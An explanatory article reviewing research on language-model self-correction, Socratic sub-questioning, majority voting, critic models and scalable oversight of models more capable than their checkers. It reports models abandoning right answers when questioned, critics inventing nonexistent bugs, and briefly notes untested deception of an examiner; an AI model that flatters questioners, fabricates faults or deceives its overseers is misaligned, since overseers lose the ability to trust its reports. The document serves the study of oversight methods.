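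Extra questions sometimes made answers worse. When ChatGPT was asked whether sound travels faster on a hot or a cold day, it correctly chose the hot day after two rounds, but with only medium confidence. A third round added hints about density and humidity, including the false claim that humid air is denser, and ChatGPT switched to "None of these". *Confidence-guided Refinement Reasoning for Zero-shot Question Answering* (2025) also found that irrelevant or wrongly answered sub-questions make final answers worse.

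### Why a majority vote is the right comparison

Three rounds of Self-Refine, in which a model criticises and rewrites its answer, take seven calls, enough for a majority vote among seven independent solutions. The vote involves no questions or criticism, so a method has to beat it with the same number of calls to show that its questions help more than solving the problem again.

Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, explain when voting works. Suppose a model solves a problem correctly with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that at least three of five attempts are right is

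10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

For *p* = 0.6 this is about 0.68, and for *p* = 0.4 it is about 0.32. With more attempts, the probability of a right majority approaches 1 if *p* is above one half and 0 if it is below. A right answer can still win with less than half of the votes if the wrong answers differ from one another. Voting therefore makes a model more reliable on problems it usually solves, but it can't correct a mistake that the model repeats on most attempts. Questions that exposed such mistakes could help the model correct them.

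Wang and colleagues compared several methods on equal budgets, including one that breaks a problem into simpler questions. Voting matched or beat most of them. One exception was a number game on which GPT-4 did much better by searching through partial solutions and evaluating them.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) repeated the comparison with significance tests. Three Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters answered 150 school and 150 competition mathematics problems, and Mirzaei counted every token that each method generated. In 36 comparisons with voting at equal token counts, the methods never did significantly better than voting. They did significantly worse in ten comparisons, all of which involved a model inspecting its own output.

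To find the reason, Mirzaei had a model write eight solutions and pick the best, then compared its pick with the most common answer among the eight. On competition mathematics, the 3-billion-parameter model's pick was right 52.0 per cent of the time, and the most common answer was right 69.3 per cent of the time. For the largest model, the most common answer did better by only one or two points, and the difference was not significant.

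None of these methods was Socratic, but the result is still a reason for caution about methods that rely on a model's judgement of its own work. Voting has limits too. *Increasing the Thinking Budget is Not All You Need* (2025) found that voting did little to improve some small reasoning models' results on competition mathematics, possibly because their answers were hard to extract.

### Socratic Self-Refine, step by step

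*SSR* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that combines sub-questions with voting. One problem in the paper involves a highway with exits numbered from 1 to 50. Exits 41 and 50 are 100 kilometres apart, neighbouring exits are at least 6 kilometres apart, and the task is to find the greatest possible distance between exits 47 and 48. There are nine gaps between exits 41 and 50, and the other eight take up at least 48 kilometres, so the answer is 52 kilometres.

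GPT-4.1-nano answered 58. It counted five gaps between exits 41 and 47 instead of six, which left it with 6 kilometres too many.

Socratic Self-Refine first has the model split its solution into sub-questions and sub-answers. The model then answers each sub-question again several times, and the method measures how many of the new answers match the original one:

agreement = matching new answers / all new answers

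The table illustrates how this could work for the highway problem. The original sub-answers come from GPT-4.1-nano's solution, but the wording of the sub-questions and the new answers are invented.

| Sub-question | Original | Five new answers | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many gaps are there from exit 41 to exit 47? | 5 | 6, 6, 5, 6, 6 | 1/5 |
| How many kilometres must they take up? | 30 | 30, 30, 30, 30, 30 | 5/5 |
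| How many kilometres remain after exit 47? | 70 | 70, 70, 70, 70, 70 | 5/5 |
| How far apart can exits 47 and 48 be? | 58 | 58, 58, 58, 58, 58 | 5/5 |

The last three sub-answers are wrong too, but they get full marks because the prompt presents the earlier steps as correct. This lets the method locate the original error and not just its consequences. Comparing answers with a program proved hard, so the model itself rates the match from 0 to 5, seeing only the original sub-answer and the new ones.

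The method then replaces the sub-answer of the lowest-scoring step with the most common new one, here 6. It shows the model its full solution, followed by a message that begins with "Wait", quotes the sub-question and the old sub-answer, and gives the replacement. The model works through the problem again. Six gaps take up 36 kilometres, which leaves 64, and subtracting 12 for the last two gaps gives 52. The whole process normally runs for three rounds.

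The final message is very leading because it names the step and supplies the answer, so the model could revise its solution just to comply. Unlike a tutor's hint, the suggested answer comes from the model's own repeated attempts.

Agreement also measures consistency rather than correctness. If GPT-4.1-nano miscounted the gaps four times out of five, the wrong count would score 4/5 and probably be kept. A correct sub-answer that the model rarely reproduces could be replaced by a wrong one.

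### Accuracy and cost

The table compares the percentage of correct answers from the method, single solutions, a vote among five solutions, and Self-Refine. The basic version of the method uses only the sub-questions. The full version also has the model check its overall plan, then tries Self-Refine in each round and uses sub-questions only if Self-Refine finds no fault.

| Model | Problems | One solution | Vote among five | Self-Refine | Socratic, basic | Socratic, full |
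|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | MATH, hardest level | 83.0 | 90.1 | 87.0 | 88.4 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | AIME 2024 | 50.7 | 60.9 | 63.3 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5-mini | AIME 2025 | 37.0 | 49.8 | 53.7 | 55.7 | 62.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Logic puzzles | 82.8 | 91.0 | 82.0 | 87.7 | 88.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | Small Sudokus | 42.4 | 62.0 | 63.6 | 93.6 | 94.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | MATH, hardest level | 74.9 | 82.3 | 68.7 | 77.1 | 76.0 |
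| GPT-4.1-nano | AIME 2024 | 27.0 | 32.8 | 28.0 | 32.7 | 27.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | AIME 2025 | 23.0 | 26.9 | 22.7 | 24.0 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Logic puzzles | 55.2 | 56.6 | 53.5 | 54.6 | 56.9 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Small Sudokus | 47.4 | 66.0 | 53.6 | 53.1 | 47.7 |

For GPT-4.1-nano, the vote beat the basic version on all five problem sets, though only barely on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. For GPT-5-mini, the basic version beat the vote on three sets and lost on two. Its largest gain was on Sudokus, whose rules make a finished grid unusually easy to check. Kamoi and colleagues had already identified easy checking as a condition for self-correction to work.

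Voting among five full solutions is also a low-compute alternative. By comparison, re-solving each of six steps five times takes 30 extra answers in a single round, although each answer is shorter than a full solution.

Shi and colleagues did make one comparison at equal cost, using GPT-5-mini on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. They plotted accuracy against the price of the computation and raised the number of parallel solutions well beyond five. For the same money, both Self-Refine and the full Socratic method beat solving the problem repeatedly and taking a majority vote, and the Socratic method did best.

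The result conflicts with Mirzaei's, where Self-Refine did worse than voting at equal cost. GPT-5-mini is much stronger than the models Mirzaei used, and it may be better at judging its own work. But the researchers ran it in its low reasoning mode. They could have spent the same money on longer reasoning before the first answer, an option the comparison leaves out.

The gains were smaller for the strongest model tested when more reasoning was allowed. On 915 mathematics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, the full method raised GPT-5's accuracy from 28.0 to 29.6 per cent. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points on questions with numerical answers and fell by 2.3 points on the others. The comparison was with a single solution, so a vote among several solutions might have raised accuracy as much.

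### A model that questions its own solution

Socratic Self-Refine takes its sub-questions from a finished solution. In *What Am I Missing?* (Luo, Dahan and Zhu, 2026), a model stopped partway through and wrote new questions meant to test a step. One question was whether "half as long" meant half the time someone spent watching television or half of the whole session. Others were less useful, such as whether the reasoning would still hold if a hall contained 1,001 students instead of 1,000.

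A model called the student writes a question and sends it to a teacher. In most of the experiments, the teacher is the same model with the same information. The teacher is instructed not to give the final answer or say whether an answer is right. The student then rewrites the step with the teacher's reply in its prompt.

The researchers also trained a probe, here a small neural network, on the student's internal activations before and after it wrote a question. The probe predicts, before the teacher replies, how often the student will reach the right answer. The table shows how good its predictions were.

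| Model | Rank correlation with correctness | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.25 | 0.197 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.24 | 0.209 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.33 | 0.195 | 0.15 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 0.21 | 0.177 | 0.11 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25 if every outcome is either right or wrong. The calibration error means that predicted and actual success rates typically differed by 10 to 16 percentage points. The paper's main text gives different, better Brier scores, from 0.157 for the smallest Qwen model to 0.121 for the largest.

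The probe picked up a real but modest signal by either set of figures. It worked best with the activations from both before and after the question, so writing the question seems to have brought out some information about whether the solution was on track. That information can't have come from the teacher, which had not yet responded.

Luo and colleagues then used the probe to decide when the student should ask the teacher a question. The student wrote several questions at a time, and if the lowest predicted success rate among them was 60 per cent or less, it sent the highest-scoring question to the teacher. In the adaptive version, a separate model trained to grade mathematical reasoning first picked out weak steps, so the student had some outside help.

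The next table shows accuracy in per cent for the adaptive version, with 95 per cent confidence intervals in brackets. The models reasoned at length before answering, and every figure, with or without the questions, is based on a majority vote.

| Model | Problems | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH-500 | 92.8 (90.3–95.1) | 92.0 (89.7–94.2) |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 96.7 (94.9–98.5) | 95.8 (94.0–97.4) |
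| Qwen3-14B | MATH-500 | 97.1 (94.2–99.4) | 96.0 (94.3–97.5) |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | MATH-500 | 91.2 (87.1–94.8) | 97.0 (95.4–98.4) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 55.6 (41.5–69.8) | 56.8 (41.5–71.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | AIME 2024 | 76.7 (60.0–90.0) | 80.8 (66.4–93.0) |
| Qwen3-14B | AIME 2024 | 80.0 (50.0–100) | 81.8 (67.8–94.1) |

Only Olmo's gain is clearly larger than chance would explain, and Olmo also wrote about 50 per cent more text when it asked questions. The small gains on AIME 2024 could easily be due to chance, since the test has only 30 problems. Luo and colleagues also report a significant gain on school mathematics for Qwen3-4B without long reasoning, from 90.6 to 93.1 per cent. But the paper elsewhere gives the accuracy without questions as 92.7 per cent, which would leave almost no gain.

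When the student asked questions at fixed intervals instead, it wrote much more text. On MATH-500, Qwen3-4B without long reasoning wrote seven times as much as it did without questions, and its accuracy fell from 86.6 to 86.0 per cent.

### Detection without recovery

The adaptive version was fairly good at choosing where to intervene. It intervened in 539 cases, and in 51.4 per cent of them the model's majority answer without questions had been wrong. When the researchers intervened on nearly every MATH-500 problem, only 21.1 per cent of these answers had been wrong. With the probe but without the separate grading model, the figure was 29.7 per cent across all the problem sets, so the grading model seems to account for much of the better targeting.

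Questioning would have helped much more if it had been used only when the model was wrong. In those cases, it raised the share of right answers by about 7.4 percentage points on average, but where the model had been right, it lowered the share by about the same amount. In the formula for the effect of questioning, (1 − *a*)*c* − *ak*, both *c* and *k* are therefore about 0.074, and *a* is 0.486 because 48.6 per cent of the answers were right at first. The two effects almost cancel, leaving a gain of 0.2 percentage points.

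The questions lowered the share of right answers by 13.8 points even where all five of the model's original attempts had been right. They raised it by 19.3 points where all five had been wrong, though there were only 28 such cases.

Luo and colleagues suggest that a question signals doubt about a step and that the student treats the doubt as feedback it should act on. If so, a model can give in to a question it wrote itself, much as it gives in to a user who asks "Are you sure?" The teacher's replies can't have helped much, because on MATH-500 only 3 to 6 per cent of them corrected the student and 22 to 25 per cent confirmed the student's work.

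A stronger teacher did not always help either. Qwen3-1.7B did worse when it sent questions to Qwen3-14B at fixed intervals than when it sent them to a copy of itself. With adaptive timing, the stronger teacher helped slightly.

### What the sub-questions contribute

Extra computation explains many, but not all, of the reported gains from methods like these. On AIME 2025, the Socratic method still beat the vote when both used the same amount of computation. It might have done so by independently solving parts of the problem again or by directing the model's attention to a faulty step.

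Solving the problem again independently has better support than Socratic prompting. Wang and colleagues found that copies of a model that read one another's answers in a debate became less varied with each round, which makes a shared mistake harder to correct. Separate attempts avoid this loss of variety. Socratic Self-Refine makes separate attempts at individual steps, and with only one step it reduces to a majority vote on the final answer. But its attempts are only partly independent because they all start from the same earlier steps.

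Madhwal, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps*, found a similar use for sub-questions. They split factual questions, such as which founding member of the European Union has the northernmost capital, into hand-checked sub-questions. If a model's direct answer differed from the one it reached through the sub-questions, the direct answer was more likely to be wrong. Having the model say "I don't know" in these cases caught errors better than standard uncertainty measures did.

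The sub-questions helped less with getting the answer right. On one set of questions, they raised Qwen2.5-72B's accuracy from 31.7 to 61.0 per cent, but this may be because the direct prompt had no instruction to write out intermediate steps. GPT-5.1, which reasons before it answers, gained at most 3.2 percentage points on any set. On another set, its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 46.1 per cent when it had to answer each sub-question in isolation.

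The evidence that focusing on individual steps helps is weaker. Shi and colleagues varied the number of steps from three to ten, and using more steps did not consistently improve results. Scoring each step also distinguished right solutions from wrong ones less well than simply asking for a judgment of the whole solution, although it caught more of the wrong ones.

In another test, the model had to restart from the faulty step instead of seeing its whole solution again. GPT-5-mini's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 62.0 to 42.7 per cent, not far above the 37.0 per cent it achieved with a single solution. Shi and colleagues think cutting the solution short removes useful context. Much of the benefit may also come from redoing the whole problem with an earlier attempt in view, whichever step the message mentions.

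One way to test this would be to send the same "Wait" message about a randomly chosen step and include the most common new answer to that step. Tyen and colleagues included a random location as a control in their tests of PaLM 2, but Shi and colleagues report no such control.

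## Can a questioner who does not know the answer find a model's errors?

The physics teachers who questioned GPT-4 about the bouncing ball knew which way the velocity graph had to slope, so they could tell which replies to question and when to stop. Someone who asks a model to check a contract or write a program often can't. Researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the problem of how people, or weaker models they trust, can check the work of a model more capable than they are.

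A tutor knows the answer, so a student who only follows the tutor's hints will still reach it, but an overseer who does not know the answer may lead a model to a wrong one. Suppose a model answers 90 per cent of questions correctly, and an overseer who would get 60 per cent right suggests an answer each time. If the model always adopts the suggestion, its accuracy falls to 60 per cent, and the overseer sees only agreement. An overseer therefore needs to question the model in ways that draw out information without revealing the overseer's own opinion.

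### Criticism that a person can check

Recognising a flaw is often easier than finding one. A reader may not notice what a summary leaves out, but can check the original text once someone points to the omission. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI used this idea in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), training models on human examples to summarise some aspect of a text, judge whether a summary had flaws, and write criticisms. In one example, the criticism was that a summary set a story in a medieval kingdom without mentioning that the kingdom is in a video game.

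Paid evaluators then looked for flaws in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had planted a subtle flaw. In half of their sessions, the evaluators saw up to eight criticisms from the model. With this help, they found about 50 per cent more flaws. They criticised 78 per cent of the model's summaries, compared with 54 per cent without help.

Some of these extra criticisms could have been wrong, so the people who had planted the flaws checked them. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed, at 71 per cent with help and 73 per cent without. But because evaluators made more criticisms with help, the number of valid ones rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary, and the number of invalid ones from about 0.23 to 0.39. Evaluators found the planted flaws 45 per cent of the time with help and 27 per cent without.

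Saunders and colleagues also asked whether the models could put into words all the flaws they detected. They compared three abilities by having a model write two summaries of the same text:

- For producing, they measured the quality of an average summary.
- For judging, they measured the quality of the summary the model rated higher.
- For criticising, they had people rate how serious the model's criticism of each summary was, and measured the quality of the one with the milder criticism.

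Selecting summaries by the model's ratings gave better results than selecting them by its criticisms, and this gap did not shrink in larger models. The models therefore seem to have had information about quality that they left out of their criticisms. That information might have been something other than a particular flaw, such as the writing style of a careless author. On addition and reading comprehension, however, the criticisms worked better than the ratings.

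### A critic for code, and the faults it invents

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 trained to criticise computer code. For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, described the bug, and checked that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The contractor then ranked several criticisms of the program, and the researchers trained CriticGPT to write the kind that ranked highly. Contractors could judge these criticisms fairly reliably because they knew of at least one real bug in each program.

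One program was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir", so it checked whether the file's path began with those characters. CriticGPT pointed out that a directory with a similar name would also pass the check. A programmer who had overlooked this could confirm it in seconds by trying a path such as "/safedir2". In the same review, CriticGPT also criticized the program for opening files only for reading, which was hardly a fault.

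Contractors preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to those of human reviewers in 63 per cent of comparisons on naturally occurring bugs in ChatGPT's code. The reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each program. However, CriticGPT reported nonexistent bugs and made trivial complaints much more often than the reviewers did, though less often than ordinary ChatGPT. Reviewers who edited CriticGPT's comments reported fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT alone, but more than reviewers who worked without help.

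McAleese and colleagues found that critics making more claims catch more real bugs but also report more false ones. They could adjust this balance by generating 28 candidate criticisms and adding a bonus to each one's score for every passage of code it commented on. A larger bonus favoured longer, more thorough criticisms with more false alarms.

They also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that a first rater had called flawless. When it flagged a problem, a person reviewed the answer with the criticism, and in 24 per cent of cases the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without criticisms, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6 per cent of "flawless" answers. The comparison favours the critic because the 24 per cent covers only answers it had flagged, and because plausible criticisms may have misled some raters.

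A more demanding experiment gave contractors pairs of solutions to hard programming problems, in which one solution passed its tests and the other failed. The contractors had 20 minutes to pick the working solution and could not run the code. An early version of the critic did not help them significantly, because it could not spot the bugs either.

OpenAI's later code reviewer can run the code and read the rest of the project. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, report that these abilities helped GPT-5 catch more critical bugs and raise fewer false alarms. To decide which comments are worth showing, they weigh the benefits against the costs:

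value = *pS* − *V* − (1 − *p*)*F*

where *p* is the probability that the comment is correct, *S* is what a correct comment saves, *V* is the cost of checking it and *F* is the damage from a false alarm. A comment is worth showing if *p* is greater than (*V* + *F*)/(*S* + *F*). If a real bug would cost 60 minutes, checking takes five and a false alarm wastes ten more, the threshold is 15/70, or about 21 per cent. A comment that takes 40 minutes to check would need to be right more than 71 per cent of the time. This is why criticism that is hard to check is of so little use to an overseer.

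Programmers changed their code after 52.7 per cent of the reviewer's comments. This figure doesn't measure how often the comments were right, since a programmer may go along with a wrong comment or ignore a good one. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review without comments as a guarantee. The same underlying model writes and reviews much of the code, so it may overlook the kinds of mistakes it tends to make.

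A critic doesn't have to be as capable as the model it criticises. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40 per cent of the problems from two years of the AIME mathematics competition criticised one that solved 71.7 per cent. The stronger model's accuracy rose to 75 per cent, a gain of only two problems out of 60. It was not benefiting just from a second attempt, because the worst critiques in a comparison of different qualities eventually made it do slightly worse than it did without criticism. Critics may not need a stronger teacher either. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains them by reinforcement learning, in exchanges with a model that revises its answers, without examples of good criticism from a stronger model or a person.

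### Cross-examination

A lawyer can expose a false statement without knowing what happened, by asking questions until the witness makes contradictory statements. Cohen, Hamri and colleagues (2023), in *LM vs LM*, applied this method to factual claims by language models. One model, the examiner, receives a claim and writes questions about it, which the model that made the claim answers. The examiner may ask follow-up questions for up to five rounds and then decides whether the claim is correct. The same model can play both roles with different prompts.

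In one example, the claim was that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. The examiner asked who the god of marriage is, who Zeus's wife is, and whether Hera is connected with marriage. The other model answered that the god of marriage is Hymenaeus and that Hera is the goddess of marriage. The examiner rejected the claim, although it had no reference work.

The table shows the results, in percentages, when GPT-3 examined its own claims and a majority of three examinations decided the verdict. For comparison, the researchers also asked the model whether it was sure, yes or no. The figures for correct claims that the model rejected were calculated from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

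| Questions | Wrong claims caught, "Are you sure?" | Wrong claims caught, cross-examination | Right claims rejected, "Are you sure?" | Right claims rejected, cross-examination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAMA (simple facts) | 18 | 78 | 2 | 5 |
| TriviaQA (trivia) | 20 | 72 | 2 | 5 |
| Natural Questions (web searches) | 21 | 77 | 7 | 20 |
| PopQA (facts about people and things) | 23 | 71 | 10 | 20 |

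Cross-examination caught three to four times as many errors as the method that allowed only a yes or no, but on the two harder sets it also rejected a fifth of the correct claims. It used far more computation, with six or seven questions per examination. Cohen and colleagues did not compare it with asking the original question several more times and checking whether the answers agreed, which might have exposed many of the same errors.

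A contradiction shows that at least one statement is wrong, but not which one. The original claim may be correct and a later answer wrong. The researchers closely read a sample of 96 examinations. In 45 per cent of the cases where the examiner rejected a correct claim, the model had answered at least one question wrongly.

A questioner who does not know the answer cannot find an error that is consistent with the model's other answers. GPT-3 or ChatGPT claimed that an octahedron has eight vertices, when it has six vertices and eight faces. Asked how many vertices an octahedron has, the model again answered eight and added that three edges meet at each one. This describes a cube, but nothing in the exchange contradicted the original claim. In about 80 per cent of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the examined model had given wrong answers. If a model's mistaken beliefs are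 consistent with each other, more questions may only produce more support for the mistake.

The examiner caught false claims more easily when the models had made them on purpose. When the researchers told GPT-3 and ChatGPT to give wrong answers, the examiner rejected between 76 and 99 per cent of the claims. The models often supplied the right information when questioned. But they hadn't been told to keep up the falsehood, so the experiment doesn't show how well cross-examination would work on a model that tries to deceive its examiner.

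A second model may help with errors that the first makes consistently. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have another model read the answer and measure how improbable it rates each token. One of their measures is perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

where *p*ᵢ is the probability the second model gives to token *i* of an answer with *n* tokens. If it gives every token a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2, and if it gives every token one tenth, the perplexity is 10. A high value suggests an error even when the first model is confident. Since the second model asks nothing, it can't lead the first one to a different answer. But two models that learned the same misconception would still agree.

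### People as examiners

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested whether people could find a model's errors by questioning it in *Confirmation bias*. They gave 192 participants two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants answered alone, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and answered again. The instructions suggested asking for specific facts first, testing each option in a new conversation, and requesting detailed reasoning. The model's direct answer was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions.

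Participants got 55 per cent right on their own and 71 per cent after questioning the model, but would have got 75 per cent by accepting its direct answers. When the model's direct answer was wrong, 72 of the 192 final answers were right, or 37.5 per cent, which is below the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the direct answer was right, participants were right about 82 per cent of the time. They had some ability to tell right direct answers from wrong ones, but they corrected fewer wrong answers than they rejected right ones.

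The researchers read the 72 conversations that ended with the right answer even though the model's direct answer had been wrong. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 supported the right option during the conversation, perhaps because participants worded the question differently. In 40, participants drew out contradictions, combined information from several lines of questioning, or both. Skilled questioning therefore corrected some errors, but only in about a fifth of the cases where the model was initially wrong.

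Half of the participants first read model-written arguments for both options. Reading these made them less inclined to move toward the model's answer and more accurate when that answer was wrong, but did not improve their accuracy overall. In a second experiment, participants searched the internet to check GPT-4's answers and became more confident in those answers, even the wrong ones.

A 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others had been more encouraging, with people working with a model outperforming both the people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that, on general knowledge questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to be right. This may be because harder questions led to longer conversations. But the participants may also have succeeded mainly by answering the questions they knew and trusting the model on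 the rest, a strategy that stops working once the model can answer every question the person can.

### Models as Socratic questioners

If people find this questioning difficult, models might do it for them. In *Socratic Questioning of Novice Debuggers*, Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues (2023) collected conversations in which an instructor helps a beginner fix a program. They used these to test models as instructors and found that GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3.5 but not as well as human experts.

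*Reasoning Trajectories for Socratic Debugging of Student Code* tested newer models on 227 faulty programs, each containing a fault caused by a known misconception. In one, a student wants the square of the average of two numbers and writes the average as `x + y / 2`, believing the computer adds before it divides. For the inputs 1 and 3, the student expects this expression to equal 2. The questions lead the student to notice that the function returned 6.25, so it must have squared 2.5, which means the computer must have divided first.

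The models first wrote a chain of deductions ending in such a contradiction and then turned each step into a question. GPT-5's chains were valid in up to 91 per cent of cases, and up to 98.7 per cent of its conversations contained only suitable questions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judged the results and agreed with a human expert on 77 per cent of a sample of chains and 97 per cent of a sample of questions. The models also wrote the students' replies, so no real students took part.

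Like AutoTutor, these questioners knew the misconception in advance. An overseer usually wouldn't know it, but could still use part of the method. The contradiction came from running the program, and anyone can compare a program's output with what its author predicted. The instructions also asked for open questions, such as "Where did the value 0 come from?", and ruled out questions that state the conclusion and ask the student to confirm it.

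A questioner who doesn't know the misconception first has to notice that an answer is wrong. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can do this in *Discerning Minds or Generic Tutors?*, using 5,177 moments from tutoring conversations about middle school science that included both right and wrong student replies. A model scored 1 for correctly stating whether the reply was right, 0.5 for implying it, and 0 for getting it wrong.

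| Model | Score on right replies | Score on wrong replies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.85 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| GLM-4-9B | 0.85 | 0.41 |
| SocraticLM, trained from GLM-4-9B | 0.91 | 0.14 |

Style may explain part of the difference, since a Socratic tutor may hint at a mistake instead of announcing it, and a hint earns only half a point. But SocraticLM averaged 0.14, so it must have scored zero on at least 72 per cent of the wrong replies, which hinting can't explain. Its developers had trained it specifically for Socratic teaching, yet it did much worse on this measure than the model it came from. Asking fluent questions is evidently a different skill from noticing errors, and an overseer who delegates the questioning to a model needs to test both.

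### Questions an overseer can safely ask

It is safest for the overseer to ask for something they can check without trusting the model: an input that makes the program fail, the clause in a contract that supports a claim, or a calculation that a computer can run. If the model invents a fault to please the overseer, the check will expose it. Checking takes little time for the path "/safedir2" but a lot for a subtle argument.

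Without such a check, an overseer can ask open questions about facts that bear on the answer, preferably in separate conversations that don't mention the original claim. Contradictions are a reason to distrust the answer, but agreement is only weak evidence for it, as the octahedron example shows. Asking for the best argument for each possible answer is also fairly safe, because this doesn't reveal which one the overseer prefers. The results with human participants suggest that this helps mainly when the model is wrong.

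When asked "Are you sure?", Claude Sonnet 4.5 spoiled almost as many answers as it corrected, so the question is less useful than it looks. A tutor who knew the answers could have kept the corrections and rejected the other changes. An overseer who didn't know them would have had almost no basis for preferring a new answer to the old one.

Questions that name an answer or assume a mistake are the least safe, because the model's agreement may only repeat what the overseer already believed. An overseer who suspects a particular step can ask the model to redo it in a new conversation, providing the information the step depends on but leaving out the earlier result and the suspicion.

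## How can one tell error detection from compliance?

An overseer who doesn't know the correct answer can't tell whether a model had a good reason for changing its own. Researchers can test this in advance by questioning the model on problems whose answers they know. Even then, the model may correct its answer without detecting the error, because it gave in, picked up the answer from the questions, solved the problem again or got lucky. Each control below rules out at least one of these explanations.

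### Right answers and sound steps

The simplest control is to ask the same questions after right answers. In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) suggested the right option to ten models after wrong answers and a wrong option after right answers. SmolLM3-3B adopted every suggestion, right or wrong, so without the control it would have looked like perfect self-correction. Gemma3-4B accepted 36 per cent of the right suggestions and abandoned 50 per cent of its right answers. Both models had to reply with a single letter, so they could not write out any reasoning.

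Measuring both rates also helps people decide whether to use a method. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) estimates them on one set of runs and applies the method to new runs only if the estimates predict a gain. In one test, a Llama model received a transcript from a Mistral model before answering. Using the transcript every time would have cut average accuracy from 85 to 65 per cent, but the rule avoided this loss.

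A model may also withdraw whichever step a question mentions. To test for this, experimenters have to ask about correct and faulty steps in the same words.

*Reclaim Evaluation* (Kwon, 2026) tested whether models could correct a shopping bill when a user blamed the wrong part of it. In one example, a customer buys seven notebooks at $4 and nine pens at $2. Kwon planted the claim that the nine pens cost $27 altogether, which led the model to a total of $55 instead of $46. In a later session, the model had only a short note about the bill, and a user said a particular part was wrong without giving the right figure. If the note listed the items and prices, models could recover the right total even when the user blamed the wrong part. They must have recalculated the bill instead of revising only the part the user named. But the starting total was always wrong, so the test doesn't show whether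 models would abandon a correct total if a user wrongly blamed part of it.

### A questioner who does not know the answer

Questioners who know the answer can reveal it without meaning to. In the early twentieth century, a German horse called Clever Hans became famous for seeming to do arithmetic. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst and the horse's owner each whispered Hans a number to add, so neither man knew the sum. According to Pfungst's account, quoted in Amusing Planet's *Clever Hans* (2020), Hans got three of 31 sums right. When the men repeated the tests knowing the sums, Hans got 29 right.

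A chatbot can't see its questioner, but it can still take cues from which step the questioner picks and whether the questions continue. *Feedback Friction* (2025) gave the feedback model the correct answer, instructed it not to reveal that answer, and masked the answer in the feedback. This hides the answer, but the choice of which steps to criticise still depends on knowing it.

A blind questioner sees only the problem and the model's solution, and asks a fixed number of questions regardless of the replies. If most corrections disappear under these conditions, they depended on what the questioner knew. The model may still have used that help intelligently, but it didn't find the errors alone.

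### Naming the fault before revising

To tell whether a model found its mistake or only solved the problem again, experimenters can make it name the faulty step and explain the error before it revises anything. Chen and colleagues applied a similar standard by counting only explicit rejections of the wrong claim.

The instructions must also let the model report that there is no error. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells a critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, to flag an error only if it can identify a specific one, and otherwise to reply "No errors found." Experimenters must then compare the step the critic names with the known location of the error, because Yeadon and colleagues found that models that treat an answer as wrong often place the error in a sound step.

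Models can locate errors in their reasoning more reliably if they write it as separate, complete thoughts, according to *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026). In the paper's method, the model identifies the first faulty thought and tries again from the last sound one. This improved self-correction by 15 to 31 per cent when a check against the known answer had already identified the wrong solutions. A comparison with restarts from a random step, which Tyen and colleagues included, would show how much of the gain depends on locating the error correctly.

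### The same information and the same computation

A content-matched control, like the plain text in the tutoring experiments, shows whether asking questions helps beyond the information they contain. With models, the comparison must also include answers that were right to begin with. Models comply with statements more readily than with questions, so statements could produce more corrections through compliance alone.

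Questioning also gives the model another attempt. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, compared revising an answer with answering again from scratch. Five models answered 709 multiple-choice mathematics questions, then saw their answers and could keep or change them. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 80.1 to 78.7 per cent, while DeepSeek-R1's rose from 94.8 to 95.3 per cent. Over ten runs, revising was no better than answering again for four models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

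People doing the same task improved from 83 to 88 per cent on average, so a second look can help without any outside information. But they may have put more effort into the second attempt, so their gain doesn't show that they found specific mistakes either.

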